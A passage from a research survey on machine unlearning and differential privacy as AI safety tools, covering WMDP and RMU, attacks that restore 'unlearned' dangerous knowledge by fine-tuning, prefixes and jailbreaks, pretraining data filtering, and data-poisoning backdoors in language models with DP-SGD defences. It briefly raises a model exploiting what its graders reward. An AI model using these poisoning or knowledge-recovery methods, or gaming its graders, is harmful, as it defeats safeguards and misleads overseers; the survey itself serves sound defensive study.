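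Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Let S_full be all 1,000 documents. Untraining aims for A(D∖S), while unlearning aims for A(D∖S_full), even though the developer can only supply the 50 documents in S. An unlearning method therefore has to generalise from those 50 documents to the rest, much as ordinary training generalises from examples to a rule. The two goals coincide if S = S_full.

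The effect of untraining on a model depends on how much the model memorised. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that a model gets it right after training on it, minus the probability that a model gets it right without training on it. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" has a high score, because no model would call it a chair without training on that mistake. If one of the 50 documents contained the only record of somebody's home address, untraining should remove the address. But if the 50 only repeat what the other 950 explain, their scores are near zero, and untraining them should not change the model.

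Membership inference, a standard test of deletion, tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. It usually relies on the probability the model assigns to the example, which tends to be higher for text the model trained on. The test is sensible for deletion requests, but Triantafillou and colleagues say it is the wrong one for safety. It might find no trace of the 50 documents in a model that can still explain the topic well, having learned it from the rest of its training data.

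A method can also work well for safety but poorly for privacy. If a developer makes the model produce gibberish whenever the topic comes up, it may fail every question about the topic, which is what a safety team wants. But a retrained model would have discussed those 50 documents normally, so an auditor could easily tell the two models apart.

Some experiments had already shown the difference. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on removing corrupted training data, in which methods that did well when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it held only some. They also cite a finding that, after unlearning with gradient ascent or a related method, models no longer produced the exact answers they were supposed to forget but did produce paraphrases. Unlearning does sometimes generalise. In one reported case, a model trained to forget the steps for theft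 may also have forgotten how to make a bomb, perhaps because harmful answers have something in common.

Triantafillou and colleagues offer their definition as a sketch. It requires a well-defined S_full, which many capabilities lack because they draw on examples throughout the training data.

### A quiz on weapons and a way to fail it

Safety researchers took up unlearning because it promised to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A chatbot that merely refuses to discuss bioweapons still has the knowledge, and jailbreaks can get it out.

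*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplied both a test and a method for unlearning. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions are proxies because they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but are not dangerous themselves. One biology question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

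The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's internal activations. The developer needs a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of harmless texts. For each token t, a word or piece of a word, let h(t) be the list of numbers that the model computes at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) the list that the original model computed there. The developer picks a random direction u and a scaling factor c, then trains the model to minimise

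E_forget[ Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ].

The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a fixed random vector, which makes them useless to the later layers. The second keeps the activations on harmless text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also outlines this method.

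This formula doesn't refer to a model retrained without the forget set. RMU keeps the name "unlearning" and the use of a forget set, but not the definition or the guarantee. It is trained and judged by whether the model fails on the dangerous subject. The model might fail because it has lost the knowledge, or because it has learned to recognise the subject and disrupt its own processing when the subject comes up, and a multiple-choice test can't distinguish between the two.

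### Ten unrelated examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only hidden it. The paper compared the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight language model, with two versions trained for the study. One used NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method. The other used DPO, a common safety-training method, to make the model refuse questions on the same subjects. The test questions were multiple-choice, and the most probable of the four options always counted as the model's answer, so a refusal could not hide it.

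RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing, and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, by only one point. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on ten examples from the retain set, which was constructed without the tested knowledge. Accuracy rose to 61.6%, recovering 92% of the loss. Since the ten examples could not have taught the model the answers, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after RMU.

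| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tune on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Remove certain directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Add an optimised prefix to the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Delete a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Read answers off the intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

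The weights in the fifth row were only 0.9% of RMU's total, but they seem to have caused the jamming, since accuracy rose by 24 points without them. RMU did better than refusal training in the last row, where the attacker looks for answers that the model has worked out but not given. It did worse against the other attacks.

The paper that introduced RMU assumed an attacker with only black-box access and reported that fine-tuning on the forget set undid the protection. Most of the attacks in the table need more than black-box access, so they don't refute the paper's narrow claim. They do refute the broader idea that unlearning removes the knowledge, which is what made it attractive.

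Even the narrow claim looks doubtful. Finding the optimised prefix requires access to the weights, but once someone has found it, anyone can type it. Łucki and colleagues also cite black-box work by Doshi and Stickland, who recovered moderate amounts of the missing knowledge from RMU models with techniques such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

In tests of this kind, a model that does well after an attacker fine-tunes it on dangerous material may have learned the material afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule this out. The tester collects facts that give almost no information about each other, such as the dates of unrelated events, and splits them into a large part T and a small part V. The developer unlearns both parts. The attacker then retrains the model on T alone, and the tester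 asks about V. Since learning T doesn't help the model work out V, if the dates in V come back, unlearning had not removed them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report that leading methods showed recovery rates above 88% in Deeb and Roger's evaluation.

This matters most for open-weight models. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own harmless documents might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

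### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started from an attacker outside RMU's threat model, someone who has the weights and can train the model further. They filtered dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a language model first learns, instead of removing it from a finished model.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, then searched all the training data and flagged any document containing two or more of them. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored some of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. They then trained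 several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens.

This is close to the ideal that Triantafillou and colleagues describe, a model trained on D∖S_full, but it uses the filter's estimate of S_full. The filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little. Standard tests of other abilities showed no apparent loss, though they could miss subtler damage.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do well above chance without knowing any biology. To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models scored no better than chance.

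They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers had usually been able to undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which quickly wore down the other safeguards in the comparison, did not restore any of the missing biology knowledge.

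O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and are only a harmless proxy. But nobody has established how much real weapons data an attacker would need, so this estimate of the difficulty is still a guess.

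The filter gives no protection against an attacker who already has the information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, mostly stopped this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably point out that someone who can look up the abstract may not gain much from the model. How much they gain depends on whether the difficulty lies more in finding the information or in understanding it.

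Filtering also requires training a new model, an expense that unlearning was supposed to avoid, and it can't fix a model that already exists. It may also work only for knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything. Within those limits, filtering held up after researchers redefined the attacker, at least for small models and multiple-choice tests.

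### What a forget set cannot cover

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

1. Suppressing outputs does not replace removing data. A filter may stop a chatbot from printing a private phone number that is still in its weights.
2. Removing data does not guarantee that related outputs disappear. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on openly licensed pictures, and it can still draw Mickey Mouse, because people had licensed their own photographs of Disney characters.
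3. A model is not the same as its outputs. A user can put the missing information into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and get the answer that the developer tried to remove.
4. Outputs are not the same as what people do with them. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need a chatbot only to explain one innocent chemical reaction.
5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences, because a method that removes one thing often damages others.

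For dangerous knowledge, much of the difficulty is deciding what belongs in the forget set. Some items clearly belong there, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. The capability may remain unless the developer removes the course material too, and then the model can't help with chemistry homework.

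Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, think this is a basic limit. They argue that facts sit in identifiable places in the training data, while capabilities emerge when a model combines many facts and skills, most of them harmless. A model that has forgotten a particular software exploit might work it out again from ordinary programming knowledge. This argument gets stronger as models get better at reasoning. It is consistent with the filtering results, which tested recall of specialised facts, but it suggests that those results could look worse for a model able to deduce facts it never read.

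Barez and colleagues add some practical limits. Deleting details about a software vulnerability keeps them from attackers, but also from defenders who could use them. A model that no longer understands security holes may fail to notice when it writes one into a program. Each round of unlearning tends to degrade the model slightly, so the damage can accumulate over repeated rounds.

Barez and colleagues also consider using unlearning against misalignment. A developer might remove a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its training works or what its human graders tend to reward, so that it could not exploit that knowledge. Here the model itself would be the adversary. They raise this as a possibility for new methods, and it would face the problems above in a severe form, because a capable model may be able to infer much about its situation from its tasks. They are more pessimistic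 about correcting a model's values by deletion, because they think values emerge from everything the model has learned, so there is no set of examples to remove.

### Methods that try to survive relearning

Since the 2024 attacks, researchers have started to treat fine-tuning as part of the threat and to design unlearning methods to withstand it. Xiao and colleagues investigated why relearning is so easy. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to a model's activations on the forget set. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent had changed the model mainly along those directions, and relearning reversed many of those changes by more than 90%. Changes along the minor directions were much more likely to survive.

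Their theory, which treats training as approximately linear, gives the share of a change that an attacker reverses as

1 − exp(−c·σ²·T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Xiao and colleagues therefore strip out the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, which forces the change into the minor ones. They call this Minor Component Unlearning.

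By the formula alone, the method slows an attack but does not prevent it, because the attacker can take more steps. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of a change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, ten steps reverse only 2.3%, but 1,000 steps again reverse 90%. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the attacker's updates along minor directions tend to cancel out, so even a very long attack could not reliably rebuild those directions. Attacks as long as those in *Deep Ignorance* would be a good test of this argument.

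They tested the method with Deeb and Roger's split, using Llama-3.1-8B, which began at 64.0% on the biology questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and Minor Component Unlearning | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking is another way of disrupting activations. CIR, which Sondej and Yang published in 2025, removes the dominant directions from the weight updates instead of the loss. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in the table. The new method adds about three points with CIR, but only about one when added to RMU without CIR. The best combination barely affected general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score from 65.1% to 64.5%, while RMU alone lowered it to 45.5%.

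Li, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different diagnosis in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They think ordinary unlearning leaves the weights that produce a dangerous answer mostly intact and recruits idle weights to suppress it. On their account, later fine-tuning disrupts the suppression and the answer comes back. Their method, FDCU, estimates which weights currently help produce the dangerous answer and limits changes to the rest, so that training has to remove the answer by changing the weights that produce it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology questions was 30.9% after unlearning and 31.5% after the attacker retrained the model on a fifth of the forget set. CIR went from 31.4% to 32.3% in the same test, so FDCU had little room to improve on it.

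These results are much better than those of 2024, and they come from a test that can detect hidden knowledge, but they cover only particular attacks. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks for later work, along with quantisation, a routine compression of the weights that can restore unlearned knowledge.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) did concentrate on prompts. Its benchmark, WMDP++, runs several jailbreaks against an unlearned model and reports the result of the most successful one. In Llama-3-8B, RMU and another method, simNPO, both looked excellent on the ordinary biology questions, scoring only 25.0% and 26.1%. Under the strongest jailbreak, simNPO's score rose to 60.1%, while RMU's rose only to 28.1%.

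Diamant and colleagues take the low score as a sign of robust erasure, but a model that disrupts its own processing could also resist prompts, and Łucki and colleagues had restored an RMU model's knowledge by changing its weights. Results from prompting also differ between the two papers. Łucki and colleagues got 53.9% from RMU on Zephyr-7B with an optimised prefix, whereas the best attack in WMDP++, which included an enhanced version of the same technique, got 36.4% from an RMU version of that model. The versions may have differed, or one team may have searched harder. Either way, 36.4% is a poor upper limit on what an attacker can do.

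WMDP++ also tests harmless subjects closely related to the dangerous ones, with 100 questions each on biology and cybersecurity. The original Llama model answered all the biology questions correctly, but after RMU it answered only 26% correctly. A language model wrote the questions and human experts checked only those on cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity score fell about as much, from 97% to 25%. RMU seems to have protected this model by ruining its knowledge of the related subjects as well as the dangerous ones. The damage was smaller in Zephyr, whose biology score fell from 98% to 47%. Zephyr's score on MMLU, which measures general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the damage.

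### Where deletion is still the point

Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance unlearning's "most viable application", because the target is a specific, identifiable set of records. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, retraining the model without that data resolves the objection. This holds even if the model can still discuss the same subjects or make some inferences about the person from other people's data, provided the company had permission to use that data. Retraining also works when the records to remove are mislabelled or outdated examples that distort a model's predictions.

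Exact methods such as SISA remain practical for models small enough to split up. For large models, Liu suggests collecting deletion requests and fulfilling them at the next scheduled retraining, which many developers do anyway to keep their models up to date. Regulators could set the deadline. Data used only in fine-tuning is easier to remove, since the developer can return to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat only that much shorter stage without the data.

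Finding the data can be harder than deleting it. It can be unclear whether a request to remove someone's photographs covers family pictures or a street scene with that person in the background. Training sets seldom record who each item concerns, and the tools for finding a face in millions of images make mistakes.

The law does not always require deletion. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge similar measures for AI models by whether the company made a reasonable effort and how hard it is to extract the information afterwards. A filter on a hosted chatbot might well meet that standard, but it would not protect an open-weight model, because users can run the model without the filter.

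## Differential privacy: from protecting one person's record to limiting poisoned data

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in a dataset can affect the results computed from it. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning is modelled on the definition of differential privacy. Researchers developed differential privacy for statistics about people, where an analyst should learn about a population without learning about any particular member. They have since used it to train language models, and some have proposed it as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave.

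### The promise to one participant

Simpler ways of protecting people in a dataset often fail. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), a standard textbook, describes how a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in "anonymised" data by matching them with public voter registrations. Publishing only totals can fail too. Suppose an analyst asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both questions are about large groups, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals X's status.

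Differential privacy relies on randomness instead. An early example comes from surveys about illegal behaviour. Each participant flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who broke the law answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't answers "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that someone broke the law, but the researcher can still estimate the share of lawbreakers by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting one half.

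The general definition compares neighbouring datasets, which are two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the survey, no answer is more than three times as likely from one kind of participant as from the other, so δ is 0 and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results. δ allows for rare exceptions and has to be tiny. Dwork and Roth warn that if δ is around one divided by the number of records, a procedure could meet the definition while publishing a few people's full records.

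Differential privacy gives a worst-case guarantee that holds however much computing power the attacker has and whatever else they know, including every other record in the dataset. Nobody can weaken it by analysing the output further. If someone runs several private procedures on the same data, the values of ε add up, so the data holder can track the total. Few tools in AI safety come with anything comparable. The guarantee is narrow only in that it protects one record at a time.

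### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Developers normally train a model on small batches of examples. After each batch, they adjust the model's weights by following the gradient, the change that would reduce the error on that batch fastest. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD, a differentially private version of this procedure. DP-SGD is still the usual way to train a private model.

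The developer first calculates a separate gradient g for each example and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit C:

g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

The developer then sums the shortened gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the noisy total to update the weights. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes the two changes as bounding each example's contribution and then adding a small amount of noise. Even an unusual example can now shift the total by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Many developers already clip gradients for other reasons, but usually after averaging over the batch, which does not limit any single example's contribution.

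Each update adds to the privacy loss, so the developer also needs a way to calculate the total over all of training. Much of the progress since 2016 has been in this calculation. Better proofs gave smaller values of ε for the same algorithm and amount of noise.

### Why smoking still causes cancer

Dwork (2011) explains the limits of the promise with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and her insurance premiums rise. The finding has harmed her, but taking part in the study has not, because her premiums would have risen even if her record had not been in the data. (The finding also helps her, since she joins a programme to stop smoking.)

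Differential privacy deliberately allows such findings. Hiding the link between smoking and cancer would protect Mary from higher premiums, but it would defeat the purpose of the study. Dwork and Roth add that a study may reveal something a person considers secret if it shows that a private trait correlates with a visible one. This does not violate the definition either, because the study would have found the same correlation without that person's data.

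Many of the harms that AI safety researchers worry about come from this kind of learning. As with the 50 documents out of 1,000, a model's knowledge of a dangerous pathogen probably does not depend on any one document. A model's general habits, such as flattering users, also come from patterns across the data. Differential privacy is not designed to prevent either, even when implemented perfectly. A developer could enlarge the unit of protection so that neighbouring datasets differ in every document on a topic, but then the model could learn hardly anything about that topic, much as if the developer had filtered those documents out.

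Poisoning looks like a better match, because the harm comes from a few records that an attacker added.

### From one record to k records

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection differential privacy gives against poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the random numbers the developer will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k records.

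Let B be the set of bad models, for example those with a backdoor. Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dₖ the dataset after k changes. The attacker could have made the changes one at a time, passing through D₁, D₂ and so on, and each dataset in this chain is a neighbour of the one before. If δ is 0, the definition applies at every step:

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ B] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ B].

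A procedure that is ε-private for one record is kε-private for a group of k records. Dwork and Roth call this property group privacy and give the example of a survey that includes several members of a family. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version that covers any cost function the attacker might want to reduce.

The bound grows exponentially with k, so it weakens fast as k increases. Suppose ε is 2 and training on clean data would produce a bad model with probability 0.1%.

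| Poisoned records | Multiplier | Highest possible chance of a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,981 | Above 100%, so no limit |

A developer can also apply the inequality to the good models, but for four poisoned records this limits the chance of a bad model to 99.97%, which is no more useful. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further, and its effect also grows exponentially with the size of the group.

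A bound above 100% means only that the proof no longer rules out an attack with four records, not that four are enough. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two simpler kinds of private learner. The attacks worked if the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allowed. Either differential privacy protects better than the proof shows, or stronger attacks exist. Testing can't settle which, for the same reason that SABRE's survival of its inventors' own attack was poor evidence that it worked.

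### How many records does an attacker need?

Researchers long described poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controls. An earlier study of pretraining assumed a share of 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attack that required a fixed percentage would become harder as models grow.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter for half of the models, and half or double that amount for the rest. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor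 was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. At the 0.1% rate assumed earlier, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison the largest model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

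Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex backdoors may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive developers' later safety training, though in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They also did not use differential privacy, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents would defeat DP-SGD.

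It does show how many records a useful guarantee would have to cover. At ε = 2, the multiplier for 250 records is e^500, a number with 218 digits. A developer would need an ε of about 0.009 to guarantee that 250 poisoned records raise the chance of a bad model no more than tenfold. That is more than 200 times stricter than ε = 2, where DP-SGD already reduces accuracy considerably.

### Does DP-SGD stop backdoors in practice?

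DP-SGD may still work against attacks that the proof does not cover. Poisoned examples often have unusually large gradients that point in unusual directions, and clipping shrinks large gradients. Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD as a defence for this reason in 2020. Razmi, Lou and Xiong report in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) that Hong and colleagues found some protection against certain kinds of poisoning but unpromising results against backdoors. In 2021 Jagielski and Oprea argued that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning, and that any protection from DP-SGD might come from settings other than the noise.

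Razmi and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on image classifiers by adding a small patch to half the training pictures in one class and relabelling those pictures as another class. Without a defence, the backdoor in their CIFAR-10 model worked 98.1% of the time. Adding more noise in DP-SGD made the backdoor less reliable, but it also made the model less accurate. The amount of accuracy lost for a given drop in the backdoor's success rate depended on the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight updates.

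Two of their other results suggest that privacy and resistance to poisoning are separate properties. One method, PATE, trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes, with some noise added, to choose labels for a "student" model. Razmi and colleagues credit much of PATE's resistance to this separation, since a poisoned record can influence only one teacher. SISA, the unlearning method, also trains separate models on separate shards. They also found that methods that keep only the labels private, a weaker form of privacy, could stop backdoors better than full differential privacy while keeping the model more accurate, if carefully tuned.

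Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tried DP-SGD on a language model in their paper on *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences against one risk affect others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 short texts to classify each as positive or negative. They poisoned some of the texts by inserting a trigger, the meaningless string "cf", and changing the label to the one the attacker wanted. To test the attack, they measured how often the trigger produced that label in new texts, and ran each version five times.

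| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated a backdoor that otherwise almost always worked when there were 67 poisoned records, but it was useless when there were 3,367. Someone who tested only one number of poisoned records could have concluded either that DP-SGD solves the problem or that it does nothing. A model trained without poison or privacy was 95.8% accurate on ordinary texts, and private training lowered that accuracy by up to 2.0 points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

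Waheed and colleagues connect this pattern to the group bound because protection fades in both as the number of poisoned records grows, but the resemblance is loose. For 67 records, the bound allows the attacker's chance of success to increase by a factor of about 10²⁹ at ε = 1 and 10²³³ at ε = 8, so it guarantees nothing in either case. The measured success rates were 2.0% and 3.6%. The theory also implies that ε should matter enormously, but the two columns are nearly the same.

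A better explanation is that clipping, rather than the formal guarantee, provides most of the protection. Waheed and colleagues note that Hong and colleagues' analysis credited clipping alone. They also suggest that the protection might fail when there are many poisoned records. DP-SGD's clipping and noise can suppress a few poisoned records because they are outliers. But thousands of them all push the weights in the same direction, and the model learns from them as it would from any common pattern, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

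So the proof holds for any attack that poisons only a handful of records. The experiments tested many more poisoned records, but with one standard attack that Waheed and colleagues did not adapt to DP-SGD. An attacker who knew about the clipping might spread the same influence over more records or make each one look more ordinary. We also can't infer from the table what would happen with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which were mixed into billions of tokens of pretraining text rather than a small set of labelled sentences.

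### VaultGemma and repeated text

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Private training required large batches and weakened the model's performance. Noise matters less when the developer averages it over more examples, so Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. Google says VaultGemma's overall performance is comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

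To test whether VaultGemma reproduced its training text, Google's researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued each with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. All the earlier, non-private Gemma models had shown some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran nearly the same test on different text in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026). They used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and excluded passages that a model could complete by simple repetition. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly. In one case it produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of apparently random characters that no model could work out from the first half.

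| Model | Private training? | Exact memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 10.7% |
| Gemma2-2b | No | 10.9% |
| Gemma-7b | No | 13.6% |

When Diwan and colleagues gave VaultGemma five attempts at each passage, the figure rose to 9.8%. Private training therefore seems to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by about 30%. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma2-2b is twice VaultGemma's size, and larger models memorise more. Llama-3.2-1B is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained differently.

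All of this is consistent with the guarantee, which covers single sequences. If a passage appears in five sequences, the group bound lets the probability of reproducing it rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If it appears in seven, the factor is about 1.2 million, which could turn a one-in-a-million completion into a near certainty. Google's pipeline could sample the same document up to seven times, and popular passages also appear in many documents. The technical report states that repeated sequences count as separate units.

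Google tested memorisation in the average case by sampling evenly from the training data, where most passages probably appear only once and models rarely memorise them anyway. Diwan and colleagues tested the worst case by choosing the passages that the guarantee protects least. They also gave the model 200 simple prompts, such as a request for someone's email address, and twice got details that matched a real person. They don't present this as proof of memorisation, because they could not search VaultGemma's training data.

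For privacy, a developer can reduce the problem by deleting duplicates or choosing a larger unit. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend protecting all of a user's data together where it is clear which data belong to whom. They explain that because VaultGemma's unit is a single sequence, the model essentially has not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain relevant information. A developer who wanted to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model could not rely on this protection, since the important facts usually appear in more than one place.

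The choice of unit also affects poisoning. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill more than 400 sequences of VaultGemma's length. An attacker who plants one long document therefore poisons several of the units used in the guarantee.

### Changing what counts as a neighbour

The definition of differential privacy works for any pair of inputs that someone wants to make hard to distinguish, so the neighbours need not be datasets. Researchers have therefore been able to apply it to other problems.

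Lecuyer and colleagues applied it to adversarial examples in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). In their method, PixelDP, the "dataset" is a single image and its "records" are the pixels, so neighbouring inputs are two versions of an image that differ slightly. The classifier adds random noise as it processes the image, and the user averages its scores for each label over many runs. (Here ε measures how much those scores can change. In the work on adversarial examples it usually means the limit on changes to the pixels.)

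Suppose δ is 0 and the average scores for the two leading labels are p₁ and p₂. A small change to the image can lower the first score to no less than e^(−ε)·p₁ and raise the second to no more than e^ε·p₂. The classifier's answer therefore cannot change if

p₁ > e^(2ε) · p₂.

If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the answer is safe for any ε below about 1.04. This certificate holds against every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, a guarantee that the broken defences against adversarial examples could not offer. Researchers later developed the idea under the name randomised smoothing. The mathematics transferred because Lecuyer and colleagues changed the unit of protection to match the new attacker. But the certificate inherits the weakness of the small-change threat model, since real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small.

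In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) apply the idea behind differential privacy to harmful information. They compare filters that judge each answer separately to the old practice of removing names from data. An attacker can get past such filters by splitting a dangerous question into innocent ones, and removing names failed because people could combine harmless-looking details. Differential privacy solved that problem by limiting the total leak, and they propose doing the same for chatbots.

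Suppose an attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question and gives the correct answer probability p before talking to the model and p′ afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues measure the leak as

p′ · log(p′ / p).

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% counts as a leak of about 2.0, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, although confidence rises ninefold in both cases. The measure ignores any confidence the attacker gains in wrong or harmless answers. A system meets the standard if the expected leak over k questions stays below a chosen limit for every attacker and every set of questions considered. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other.

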